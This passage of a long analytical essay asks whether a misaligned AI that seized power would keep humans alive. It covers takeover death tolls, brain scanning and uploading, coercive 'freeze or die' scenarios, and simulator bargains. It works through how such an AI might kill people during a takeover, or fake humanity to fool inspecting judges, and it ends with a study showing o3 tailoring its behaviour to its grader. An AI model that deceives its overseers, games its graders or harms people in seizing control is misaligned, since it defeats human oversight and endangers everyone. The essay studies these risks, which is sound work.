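Matolcsi would still give two planets to an AI that left "some human population" permanently alive and free, but he doesn't say how many people that means. The number makes little difference to the AI if people live on an open Earth, but a great deal if they live in shelters. At the rate needed to move everyone within a month, the AI could move 40,000 people in thirteen seconds, so the delay would be little more than the time needed to make the journey and build a small town.

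For biological reasons, a healthy population needs a minimum number of founders, and much of the work on that number comes from people planning voyages between stars. *World ships* (2020), a paper on the feasibility of very large spacecraft that would carry people for generations, notes that population geneticists, conservation biologists, anthropologists and planners of space settlements have all asked what the minimum is, for different reasons. The published answers range from about a hundred to tens of thousands.

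The anthropologist John Moore concluded that a 200-year mission that nobody could join or leave should start with 150 to 180 people, according to *HERITAGE* (2017), a paper simulating such crews. In *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018), Marin and Beluffi simulated a voyage of 6,300 years. A crew of 34 breeding pairs had a 94% to 98% chance of arriving in full genetic health, and a crew of 49 pairs, or 98 people, always did. The anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated that a trip of only five generations would need between 14,000 and 44,000 people, and recommended 40,000. In 2020, Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that a settlement on Mars would need 110 people, based on the hours of work required to make everything they needed rather than on genetics.

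It looks odd that the longest voyage needs the fewest people. Marin and Beluffi get their low number by controlling reproduction. Each year the ship adjusts how many children people may have, and close relatives may not have children together. Smith allowed for a disaster along the way and wanted to preserve far more of humanity's genetic variety. A standard formula in population genetics shows how much this second aim matters. If a population always has $N$ people who breed at random, the share of its original variety that remains after $t$ generations is about

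$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N}\right)^{t}$$

With 100 breeders, a population keeps 98% of its original genetic variety after five generations but only 35% after 210, or about 6,300 years. With 20,000 breeders, it keeps more than 99% after 210 generations. Losing variety isn't necessarily fatal. Geneticists estimate that our ancestors had an effective breeding population of only around 10,000 for much of their history. But Matolcsi asks for at least a billion years, or over 30 million generations, and neither population would keep any of its original variety for that long. Both would have to rely on new mutations or help from the AI.

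The smallest of these populations can't be free in Matolcsi's sense, because 98 people can survive for 6,300 years only if somebody tells them when to have children and forbids some couples from having them. To satisfy a judge who rewards freedom, an AI would therefore have to preserve a large population or use medicine to make such rules unnecessary.

Stored genomes would remove the need for a large population to preserve genetic variety. One person's genome takes about 1.5 gigabytes, so the genomes of all eight billion people would take $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ bytes, less than a hundredth of the data in a single full-resolution brain scan. The AI could edit lost genetic variants back into each new generation, or start some pregnancies from frozen embryos. It could also do most of the work that Salotti's settlers had to do for themselves. With this help, a few dozen people could keep the species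 going, and with artificial wombs the AI could let everyone die and restart the species later.

A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how a sufficiently stingy AI might preserve humanity. The AI would keep genetic data and archives of the Internet, grow new humans when they were no longer in the way, and raise the first of them among AIs pretending to be people. The plan would kill everyone now alive but, according to the comment, preserve the future of humanity.

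The AI would lose almost nothing by letting living humans die and regrowing the species later. Research databases already hold hundreds of thousands of complete genomes, and fertility clinics keep large numbers of frozen embryos, so it wouldn't need to collect anybody. An alien biologist might reward the AI as much for the regrown species as for the original. Matolcsi wouldn't, because he wants his friends and their children to live. If a judge offered a reward for "the survival of humanity" without saying more, the AI would be free to choose the regrown version.

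Preserving human culture would take more people than preserving the species. The world has roughly 7,000 languages, so a group of 10,000 could include only one or two speakers of most of them, and a language rarely survives with so few. The AI could keep recordings and teach the languages to later generations, but people would then be learning their own traditions from the AI.

### Deaths during the takeover

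Everything so far assumes the AI has already won. Judges can do much less for people who are alive while it is still fighting for control, because sparing them then could make it lose everything, rather than the month or year it would lose by sparing them after the takeover. In the most generous case considered earlier, humanity's friends could offer the AI about one part in a hundred million of a universe. That might persuade it not to kill people if killing them would raise its chance of victory by less than one in a hundred million, but it would not deter an AI that expects a real advantage. Greenblatt likewise thinks a very small motive to keep people alive would do little to prevent these deaths, though it could be enough to save people from the industrial expansion that follows.

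Christiano gives several ways an AI takeover could kill many people. Killing many people may make the takeover more likely to succeed, and failed attempts may also kill many. An AI that has won but isn't completely dominant may be safer if it exterminates most of the people who could still threaten it. If many rogue AIs are competing, it is more likely that one of them would benefit from releasing a pandemic. A fairly weak AI might also threaten people to make them back down and then have to carry out its threats.

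Readers of Greenblatt's post thought he had underestimated the danger. One suggested that an AI with enough robots and factories to rebuild could start a nuclear war, which would harm humans far more than machines. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of the population, and guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Another reader objected that leaders of coups want people to rule over, which an AI wouldn't. This is a serious weakness in the comparison with coups. Greenblatt answered that rulers of countries with great mineral wealth don't need many citizens either. He also thought that killing people early might provoke a stronger response, and that the AI could build up power slowly instead. That gives the AI a reason for restraint only while it still has something to fear from the survivors.

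Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die, and that there is a 25% chance of human extinction. He arrives at these figures by adding up three causes:

| Cause | Chance that many or most people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% |
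| The takeover itself | Not given; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

(The figures for the takeover assume that industry hasn't already caused extinction.) In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the total is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

In these numbers, he counts it as death if the AI uploads people who would object even after thinking it over, or changes their minds so much that they become very different people. Extinction means that no human is left within 300 years, and people living in shelters count as survivors. The 75% chance of avoiding extinction is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone would be free.

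The estimates also cover every motive an AI might have for sparing people, including its own kindness. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive, and allows a 20% chance that the motive wouldn't be enough. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI saves people from the industrial expansion. In the comments, he put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at about 50% and attributed the rest to trade, which includes trade with simulators, distant civilisations and aliens the AI expects to meet. With kindness alone, the same calculation gives about 40%. On his guesses, hidden judges add about thirty percentage points to the chance that a small motive keeps people alive once the AI has won, but hardly anything to their chance of surviving the takeover.

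## Stored brain scans and simulated humans

If the judges cannot offer the AI enough to keep people alive, it may still find it worthwhile to store scans of their brains. Matolcsi would give it two planets in return for uploads whose experiences resemble those of living people, and Soares thinks some aliens might buy the scans. The humans would survive this way only if a computer could restart a mind from a scan and the person who woke up were the same one who had been scanned.

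Nobody has yet restarted the mind of any animal in this way. To explain what it would take, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation produces the same behaviour as a brain by any means that works, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causal processes inside the brain. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a woman's diary. It might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

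The AI could build simulations of many people from the messages and posts it will already have read, but it would need their brains to build emulations.

### From a living brain to a running mind

A brain starts to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply, so the AI would first have to preserve it. The founder of Nectome, a brain preservation company, describes her method in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. She washes out the blood and pumps in aldehydes, chemicals such as formaldehyde that bind the brain's proteins in place. Over several hours she adds a kind of antifreeze, which lets the brain cool to a glassy solid without forming ice. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, whose foundation had offered a prize for this, watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig and imaged the samples himself. He and a fellow judge could follow neurons through the tissue.

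The pumps have to start within about twelve minutes of the heart stopping, according to Nectome's experiments on rats. The best human brain the founder has preserved came from a man whose body she treated 90 minutes after an assisted death, and Hayworth doesn't think anyone could trace its wiring. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a woman whose autopsy took place 20 hours after she died. Pathologists could still see her synapses, but the surrounding tissue was full of holes. No country allows preservation to begin before the heart stops, according to the medical information service epocrates. An AI in control of the planet could ignore that rule and connect the pumps while people were unconscious but alive.

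Stopping a brain's activity doesn't seem to erase the person. During some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. The review *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites these patients, along with avalanche victims whose hearts had stopped in the cold, as evidence that the brain's lasting structure holds what matters. Short-term memory is probably more fragile, so a restored person might not remember the scanner. In one experiment, worms kept a learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes this experiment but notes that one of its authors ran it and that nobody has independently replicated it.

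The next step destroys the brain, because machines cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. At 30 nanometres, a human brain would yield over five million slices. An electron microscope photographs each one. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

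Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long a signal takes to cross or how easily the receiving cell fires. Many of these properties depend on molecules that electron microscopes barely detect. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes can make out the synapses, and it keeps chemical labels that identify some of the molecules. The compact archive described earlier, with ten bytes for each synapse, would discard most of this information. Storage is a small part of what the AI gives up, so it has little reason to risk discarding details that matter.

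Finally, someone has to turn the map into a working model. Each neuron needs equations for when it fires, and each synapse needs rules for how it strengthens or weakens with use, without which the upload could not learn. The model also needs a real or virtual body to supply sights, sounds and hormones. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the brain's structure alone doesn't determine many of the model's settings. They would like recordings of the same brain's activity from before death, both to choose the settings and to check the finished model.

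### Flies, fish and a speck of human cortex

The largest complete brain map is of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in September, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and it includes the nerve cord that carries signals between the brain and the body. Januszewski and Jain (2026), two of the Google researchers involved, write in *A connectomics milestone* that it came from a decade-long partnership. They expect a complete, human-checked map of a young zebrafish next. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the fly, and they say that modelling them remains out of reach.

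The largest human sample at this resolution is still the cubic millimetre of cortex used for the earlier storage figures. People had fully checked only 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells by 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a finished neuron cost about $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

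Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, but no one has yet turned the diagram into a working simulation of the animal. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that nobody could simulate a brain from its wiring diagram alone. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. No one has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

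Eon Systems nevertheless announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, said in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the fly showed 91% behavioural accuracy using only the connections between neurons, their strengths (estimated by counting synapses), which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. In Eon's video, a virtual fly walks around a sandpit, grooms itself and looks for banana.

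*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published within weeks, criticizes the demonstration. The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds at a time. Eon's software then read a few hand-picked neurons and turned their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". A separate program, already able to produce walking and grooming, moved the legs. If Eon had replaced the brain with a short script that made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it found sugar, the video would have looked much the same. Eon acknowledged most of these limits in its own blog post. When the male fly map came out in September, hobbyists made virtual flies play video games, and Mineault found that most of the ones he could inspect also relied on something other than the connectome.

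Scientists at Stanford University plan to build a digital twin of the human brain by training a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it will work or be useful. Even if it works, a model that learns to predict a brain's activity may be closer to the diary model than to an upload.

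An AI capable of taking over the world could presumably map brains faster than human researchers can. It could build better microscopes and wouldn't need to pay anyone $100 to check a neuron. But it couldn't recover information that its preservation method had destroyed or never captured, so it would have to guess what a mind depends on before it preserved anyone.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

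Human experts are divided on this. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including 33 specialists in how the brain stores memories and 279 people recruited through a computational neuroscience conference. The survey asked them to assume that aldehydes and cold had preserved a brain perfectly.

| Question | Median probability |
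|---|---|
| Could anyone, in theory, decode at least some long-term memories from the brain? | 41% |
| Could anyone emulate it accurately enough to reproduce its long-term memory, using activity recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
| Could anyone do so with recordings made from the same brain while it was alive? | 62% |

Answers to the first question clustered around 75% and around 10%, on either side of the median. About 70% of participants agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths. But only 46% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a frozen snapshot of the entire brain, molecules included, and 32% disagreed. The memory specialists' median answer to the first question was 30%, against 50% for everybody else, though the difference could be due to chance.

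These numbers are rough impressions. Emulating a brain takes far more information than recovering a single memory, yet participants gave the two almost the same odds. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group responded to the invitation. The median participant expected a human emulation around 2125, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says one is likely a few decades away.

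Raising the odds from 40% to 62% would matter to an AI that wanted its scans to work. To do that, the AI would have to record people's brains in action before preserving them, using instruments that don't exist yet, and the delay would put more galaxies out of its reach. An AI expecting a small reward would probably skip the recordings and accept the lower odds.

The AI could also improve the odds by keeping the brains themselves. Eight billion human brains weigh about 11 million tonnes and would fit in a cube 220 metres on a side. They would be around thirty million times lighter than the archive of hard drives. The AI could preserve everyone, resume its expansion, and scan the brains centuries later, when it knew what to look for. If it scanned them at once and missed something important, it would already have destroyed the only originals.

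Preserving everyone quickly would still be a huge operation. Nectome's procedure took nine hours for a rat. If it also took nine hours for a human, an AI that allowed itself three weeks would need about 140 million preservation stations running day and night. This is one reason to expect an AI with a tight budget to preserve only some people, or to do the job badly.

### Whether anyone has survived

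Suppose the scan is good enough that the emulation behaves exactly as the person would have. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the word "upload", unlike "model", implies that the thing in the computer is in some sense the original. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes someone the same person over time, and their answers fall into three main groups.

On the psychological view, you survive as long as someone in the future carries on your memories, intentions and character in the right way. On the bodily view, you are a living organism, or perhaps a living brain, and you survive as long as it does. On the further-fact view, your survival depends on something besides your psychology and your body, such as a soul, so two futures could match in every atom and memory even though you existed in only one of them.

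The AI could keep four quite different things, and each view treats them differently.

| What the AI keeps | Psychological view | Bodily view | Further-fact view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan that nobody ever runs | No one wakes up | Dead | Probably dead |
| A scan that a buyer runs later | Survives, if the mind is unaltered and there is only one copy | Dead | Nobody can tell |
| An upload that runs continuously | Survives | Dead | Nobody can tell |
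| New simulated humans with no link to anyone who lived | None of us has survived | None of us has survived | None of us has survived |

An unopened scan is like a patient whom surgeons have cooled and not yet rewarmed. If they rewarm her, we say she survived the operation, and if they never do, she died, though it is hard to say when. A defender of the psychological view might therefore have to wait millions of years to learn whether a person in the archive is alive, because that depends on whether a buyer turns up.

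Uploads that run from the start avoid the wait, but they raise a problem that David Chalmers examined in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. In his destructive case, a machine preserves a brain, records it layer by layer and starts an emulation on a computer. If a better machine could do this without harming the brain, the original man, whom Chalmers calls BioDave, would get up and go home while DigiDave woke in the computer. DigiDave would seem to be a different person, since BioDave would still be around. Killing BioDave wouldn't turn DigiDave into him, so the destructive machine seems to kill the original person and make a duplicate.

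Chalmers's gradual case supports the opposite conclusion. Tiny devices replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with parts that do the same job, and he goes on talking and working throughout. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. It is hard to name a month in which Dave died, which suggests that he survived. But it is also hard to see why speed should matter, and if the devices replaced everything in an hour or a second, the result would be much like destructive uploading. Chalmers found the gradual case persuasive enough to say he would happily upload that way if he could, but he was less sure about the fast version.

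An AI that uploads people to avoid what it would lose by keeping them alive will use fast uploading, which philosophers trust less than gradual uploading. Gradual uploading requires a living person at every stage, so the AI would first have to build the shelters or spare the Earth, and would lose about as much as if it kept people alive.

Academic philosophers are sceptical about uploading. In David Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 54% of those who answered thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and a little over a quarter thought the person would survive. In the same survey, about 44% favoured the psychological view of personal identity, 19% a biological view and 15% a further-fact view. Some supporters of the psychological view apparently believe that uploading kills. They may doubt that a computer could be conscious, or think that memories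 must be carried forward by a living brain. The question didn't separate gradual from destructive uploading, so the results can't show how many would change their answer if the process were slow.

An AI that keeps the preserved brains might satisfy a few of the doubters. Nobody knows how to reverse the effect of aldehydes on living tissue, but if that became possible, someone who held the bodily view could count the repaired brain as the same one. This is much less plausible once a machine has cut the brain into five million slices.

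Newly made simulated humans are philosophically the simplest case. They may be conscious and may lead excellent lives, but nobody who was alive at the takeover is among them. A judge who only wanted humans to exist somewhere could still be satisfied.

But the boundary between restored people and new ones can blur. The second question in the neuroscientists' survey already let the emulator borrow details from other brains. If a scan had gaps, the AI could fill 1% of them with averages, or half of them. It could even work without a scan, using a person's genome, photographs and emails, which is a version of what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading. The resulting person would have the right name and face and would tell the right stories, but many of her memories would be invented. The AI has a strong reason to drift towards this method, because it wouldn't have to collect the people it reconstructed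 from existing files.

### Two ways of counting the dead

Greenblatt avoids most of this philosophy by letting each person decide. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an upload counts as a death if the person didn't agree to it and would still object on reflection. The objection can be to what happened after the upload, so someone who liked the idea of uploading but hated her new existence would count as dead. He sets aside simulated humans who don't derive from anyone now living.

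This has odd results. Two neighbours could go through identical scanners, and one would count as dead and the other as alive because they had different opinions. The count could also change for years as uploads discovered what their lives were like. These results are tolerable if the aim is to measure how badly an outcome treats people by their own standards, which seems to be what Greenblatt wants.

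The definition is less helpful for stored scans. Greenblatt describes uploading as digitising and emulating a brain, so presumably a scan that nobody runs isn't an upload and the person has died. But he doesn't say how long a willing person's scan can be stored before it is run. His test for human extinction covers the 300 years after the takeover, and the aliens who might buy the archive are probably tens of millions of years away.

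Soares expects that most ways of saving people as backups would involve a step most people would call death. He asks what we should say if aliens bought several copies of you, if you first woke up in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or if the buyers distorted your mind before restoring it. He considers the subject a tangent and leaves these questions open. He doesn't think the possibility of aliens buying backups deserves a caveat when explaining the basic danger, though he is happy to acknowledge it and to grant that some people think it likely.

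Copies raise the most awkward question for the psychological view. If two buyers each restore you, both of the resulting people remember your life, but they can't both be you because they are two different people. Some philosophers answer that you survive only if there is exactly one copy. In that case, the person the first buyer restored would be you until the AI sold the file again, perhaps in another galaxy, and would then stop being you without noticing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used cases like this to argue that identity isn't what we should care about, and that having two people carry on your mental life is about as good as ordinary survival. On his approach, if a buyer edits the copies, how much of you remains is a matter of degree. Removing a phobia would leave most of you, much more than would remain if the buyer replaced your loyalties and half your memories.

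The definition of death can change the death toll by billions. Suppose the AI scans all eight billion people without asking, runs every scan, and a quarter of the uploads are content with what happened. Greenblatt would count six billion deaths. By the standard Soares has in mind, all eight billion people would have died, and the uploads would be new people with very good memories of them.

An AI that expected Greenblatt's standard would have a reason to ask people first. But even if only a tenth refused, 800 million people would need shelter. The judge would have to increase the reward enough to make up for the delay.

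### Freeze or die

Greenblatt has described what an AI that isn't prepared to wait could do. He thinks it reasonably likely that an AI which spends only a tiny share of its resources on humans would first kill hundreds of millions of them in a conflict, then quickly round up most of the rest and let them choose between being frozen and being killed. He says this would look extremely bad to most people, though it fits his view that such an AI would make some effort on humanity's behalf.

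Freezing people may not preserve them. A body simply put in a freezer fills with ice crystals, and Nectome's human cases show how much damage a delay can do even with the right chemicals. People who chose the freezer might all be as dead as those who refused, unless the AI gave each of them hours of careful treatment. The AI has a reason to do this if it expects a buyer to inspect the brains, but much less reason if it expects the judge to ask only how many people accepted.

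Most people would presumably accept, since the alternative is certain death, but it isn't clear that this would count as consent. We don't usually say that a surgeon forced a patient with gangrene to agree to lose a leg, even though the patient had no good alternative, but the surgeon didn't cause the gangrene. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Robert Nozick suggested that a proposal is a threat if it makes someone worse off than they would have been in the normal or morally expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better off. By this test, the freezer is an offer if we assume that the AI's industry will make the planet too hot to live on anyway, but a threat if people were entitled to go on living on the Earth. The AI would naturally prefer to call it an offer, because it chose the industry that heats the planet.

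Greenblatt's test avoids part of the problem because it depends on what people would think on reflection, not on what they said under threat. But a woman who wakes up as a healthy upload might be glad that she chose freezing over death and still be furious that the AI had made her choose. Whether she is fine with the upload depends on which alternative she compares it with, and the definition doesn't specify one.

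About two billion people are children under 15, and others have advanced dementia or don't understand the question. Doctors usually let a parent or guardian decide for them, but guardians are supposed to choose in the patient's interest from the treatments available, and here the AI has left only one.

Anyone who wants Nectome to preserve them today must be terminally ill and swallow the lethal medication themselves. Doctors disagree about relaxing these requirements. In a survey of 334 American physicians reported by epocrates, 44% supported starting the procedure once a willing patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 29% opposed it.

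Those patients know who will look after their brains, but the people in Greenblatt's scenario would have to choose without knowing whether anyone would ever open the archive, how many copies the buyers would make, or what the buyers would do with those copies. The AI couldn't tell them, because it wouldn't have met the buyers yet.

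## Whether appearances would satisfy the judges, and for how long

The aliens who opened that archive would be taking a risk too, because they would have only the AI's word that the minds in it had ever belonged to real people. An AI that keeps humans purely for a reward has no objection to making a facsimile that resembles humanity without continuing the people who existed. It will preserve real people only if it expects the judge to notice the difference.

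How good at noticing does the judge have to be? Let $d$ be the probability that he spots a facsimile and refuses to pay, and suppose that making one loses the AI almost nothing. As before, $p$ is the AI's probability that a simulator is watching and will pay, $r$ is the payment for real humans, and $c$ is what the AI loses by sparing them in base reality. Faking is the better choice when

$$p\,r\,(1-d) > p\,r - (1-p)\,c$$

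which simplifies to

$$d < \frac{(1-p)\,c}{p\,r}$$

Suppose the AI must give up three galaxies to let humanity survive in freedom, and the judge offers four galaxies for doing so. If the AI thinks it is as likely as not to be in a simulation, it will fake humanity unless it expects the judge to catch at least three in four facsimiles. If it is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, a judge who catches one in a hundred is enough to keep it honest, because faking saves it the three galaxies only if it is not in a simulation.

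### What each judge can inspect

Simulators should catch nearly all of them. The AI's mind is part of the computation they are running, so they can pause it, copy it and read its plans. They also have a complete record of everyone who was alive before the takeover, and can compare it with whoever is there afterwards. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi expects superintelligent advisers to help inspect. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, he would use a physical planet under a false sky and watch it with tiny robots.

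But no simulator inspects an AI in base reality, so it could replace everyone on Earth with facsimiles without being punished. It stays honest only because it can't tell that nobody is watching. A thorough inspection therefore protects real humans only if the simulation is also convincing. To avoid hurting anyone, Matolcsi would prefer the people in the simulation to be facsimiles too, either imitations without consciousness or volunteers from outside playing a part. An AI that could tell real people from imitations would know which world it was in.

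Aliens who arrive after 50 million years can examine only what the AI has kept. Light that left the Earth at the time of the takeover would reach the meeting place at about the same time as the AI's probes, but the aliens would need a telescope some 1,600 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to make out anything a kilometre across. They could check whether the archive is consistent, for example whether two sisters remember the same kitchen. An AI that had read the Internet and had millions of years to spare could make most of these details agree.

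The AI would also gain a lot by forging the archive. Spending two weeks collecting and scanning people would lose it some 12 billion stars, so an alien buyer's offer of one star would give it no reason to scan anyone. (An AI that can scan people later without delaying its expansion may as well sell a real archive.) Buyers who understand this will offer less for every archive, including the genuine ones, as people do for used cars. An honest AI could try to reassure them by keeping the preserved brains or opening its own records, but it would have had 50 million years to tamper with both. A forgery would probably pass unless the aliens knew enough about such AIs to predict which ones cheat.

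A distant trader has to rely on prediction for everything. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares doubted that such a trader could even predict what the AI wants, since one AI will make paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that the survivors could simulate the creation of many AIs and reward each goal as often as it comes up. Every AI would then know that they were rewarding its goal about as often as AIs with that goal win. He says he is a little worried that he has this wrong.

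The same sampling would show how many of those AIs fake humanity. Staging a performance is useless if the judge never looks at the Earth. If the AI decides to fake humanity, that is also evidence that similar AIs do the same, and a good predictor will have allowed for it. But the trader may be unable to predict fine details, and the AI could cheat on those. For example, the trader might foresee that this type of AI keeps humans in some form, but not that it removes their bad tempers.

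### Facsimiles the AI would like better

An AI might also make a facsimile without trying to deceive anyone, much as people, in Soares's comparison, remake the environment they set out to preserve. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. The post itself says we are safe only if the AI enjoys having us around more than "whatever plethora of puppets it could build by disassembling your body". For example, an AI that liked human conversation could use our atoms to make something that converses better.

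One reader expected this to get worse as the AI becomes more capable. A weak AI that cares about something to do with humans may find that keeping humans alive and well is the easiest way to get it. A superintelligence has many more options, and the best one probably doesn't involve us.

An AI that only wants to please a judge has no such taste of its own. It will make whatever the judge would reward most, so if he wants the actual people and can recognise them, the AI gains nothing by making improved versions. Matolcsi's terms are fairly safe here because he mainly asks the AI to leave people alone, which is hard to overdo. His bonus for improvements that the inhabitants don't really mind is easier to exploit. The AI could earn it by making good improvements or by raising generations of people who mind less. A simulator reading the AI's plans would see which it was doing, but a distant trader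 might not.

Greater intelligence would also affect the two AIs differently. The one with a slight liking for humans would find better substitutes for us. The one that wants to please its judge would understand him more precisely, including what he will never check. It would end up with something very close to humanity wherever he looks and save resources everywhere else.

### Why the promise has to come early

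Even a simulator whom nobody can fool has influence only while the AI thinks he may exist. Matolcsi expects this belief to weaken as the AI expands, because simulating thousands of settled galaxies takes far more resources than simulating one planet. Suppose the AI begins 99% sure that it is in a simulation. It thinks simulators would keep only a tenth of simulations running after the AI settles the solar system, a tenth of those after it reaches the nearby stars, and a tenth of those after it fills the galaxy. Its probability of being in a simulation then falls to 91% after the first stage, 50% after the second and 9% after the third. At 9%, a reward of ten planets for sparing one has an expected value of 0.9 planets, slightly less than the AI gives up.

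A larger reward should help deter an AI, but only while the AI thinks the reward is still to come. Four galaxies hold about 400 billion planets, so a one in 400 billion chance of getting them should deter an AI with only the Earth left to gain. In Matolcsi's scheme, however, the simulators appear as soon as they have checked the AI's work. If an AI spared everyone, waited a year and met nobody, it would have strong evidence that nobody was coming, and it could then kill people and take the Earth.

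This is why he wants the AI to write its billion-year promise to spare humans into its own code before it becomes much smarter. In a simulation, the judges inspect the new code and reward the AI. In base reality nothing happens, and the AI goes on to settle the universe. It becomes steadily more confident that nobody was watching, but by then its code prevents it from killing anyone.

Until it has done this, the AI may not investigate whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi rules out building successors clever enough to see through the deception, settling space on a large scale, and running calculations chosen because they would take a lot of computing power to simulate. He also anticipates an AI that tries to create a permanently miserable being to see whether kind simulators step in. The simulators would stop the AI in time, and it might lose the server that he would normally give even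 to an uncooperative AI.

An AI that followed updateless decision theory wouldn't need new code to go on sparing humans after it learned that its world was real. Such an agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Matolcsi's readers discussed this using a familiar example in which a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the driver predicts, accurately, that the man will pay from a cash machine when they arrive. Once in town, the man would be richer if he walked away, but an updateless agent pays. One reader found it puzzling that an agent should want to overrule a later self who knows more. Another answered that the later self has different incentives, which is the reason to commit in advance. Nobody knows which kind of agent the AI will be, and even a reader who preferred the updateless theory to its rivals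 no longer fully endorsed it.

The AI's reason to satisfy the other judges doesn't depend on believing that it is simulated. It has a reason to keep something of humanity for aliens until it has met everyone who might buy it. No signal passes between the AI and a distant trader, so it will never see the trader fail to keep its side of the deal. That incentive lasts for as long as the AI accepts the reasoning behind it, though a cleverer AI might find a flaw in that reasoning.

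### Where the promise can fail

The promise has to survive every later version of the AI. If the AI redesigned itself once a century, it would do so ten million times in a billion years. For the promise to have a 90% chance of surviving them all, each redesign could have only about a one in a hundred million chance of losing it.

Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI would basically have to solve alignment to do this. Its makers have just failed at that problem, and it may not yet build the smarter successors that could help. But unlike its makers, it can experiment on copies of itself, and its goal of leaving the people on one planet alone is narrower than serving everything humans value. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs, since he expects a careful AI to do this work anyway. If he is wrong and keeping the promise takes an extra five years, the AI loses 15 galaxies, nearly four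 times what the judge in our example offers.

The AI also drafts the promise. It could define humans as the people alive at the takeover, and the promise would then expire in little more than a century. The simulators' advisers would notice that, but they might miss a subtler loophole, and the AI has to guess what they would miss. Greenblatt warns that a young AI may predict distant judges poorly, and that is especially serious here. As it grew cleverer, the AI would understand the judges better and might see, for example, that they wanted people to be free to settle other planets. By then it might be unable to revise its early promise.

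The judges have not committed to anything. Matolcsi worries that once he and his friends have survived and a million years have passed, giving up ten planets to save one will look like a bad bargain. He wanted to commit his future self to the bargain now. One reader thought he should promise only to think carefully, since acausal trade could be dangerous, and another doubted that anyone today can commit people living after such a change. Matolcsi then suggested a weaker promise, to go ahead if no serious new drawbacks appear and the pros and cons still look roughly as they did in 2024.

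A third reader thought that a young AI would put the chance of payment at one half and still accept. That depends on how sure it is that it is in a simulation. With four galaxies on offer and three to lose, an AI at even odds expects

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$$

galaxies, so it would refuse. An AI that was 99% sure would accept easily.

### Models that act for whoever grades them

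Researchers cannot test an AI that has taken over the world, but they can test whether current models change their behaviour to suit a judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The judge was the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. This training has the model practise tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behaviour.

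The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which the grader preferred one thing and somebody else preferred the opposite. If they had simply told the model what the grader wanted, it might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. In one version, the grader likes single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership likes double ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If each copy writes what its own grader is supposed to like, the model is following the grader. The opposing party was important because, in early trials with only one party, models tended to assume that everyone else shared its preference.

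The team took four versions of o3 without safety training, saved at different stages of its training. For each version, they trained 36 models, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences among the other three changed much less.

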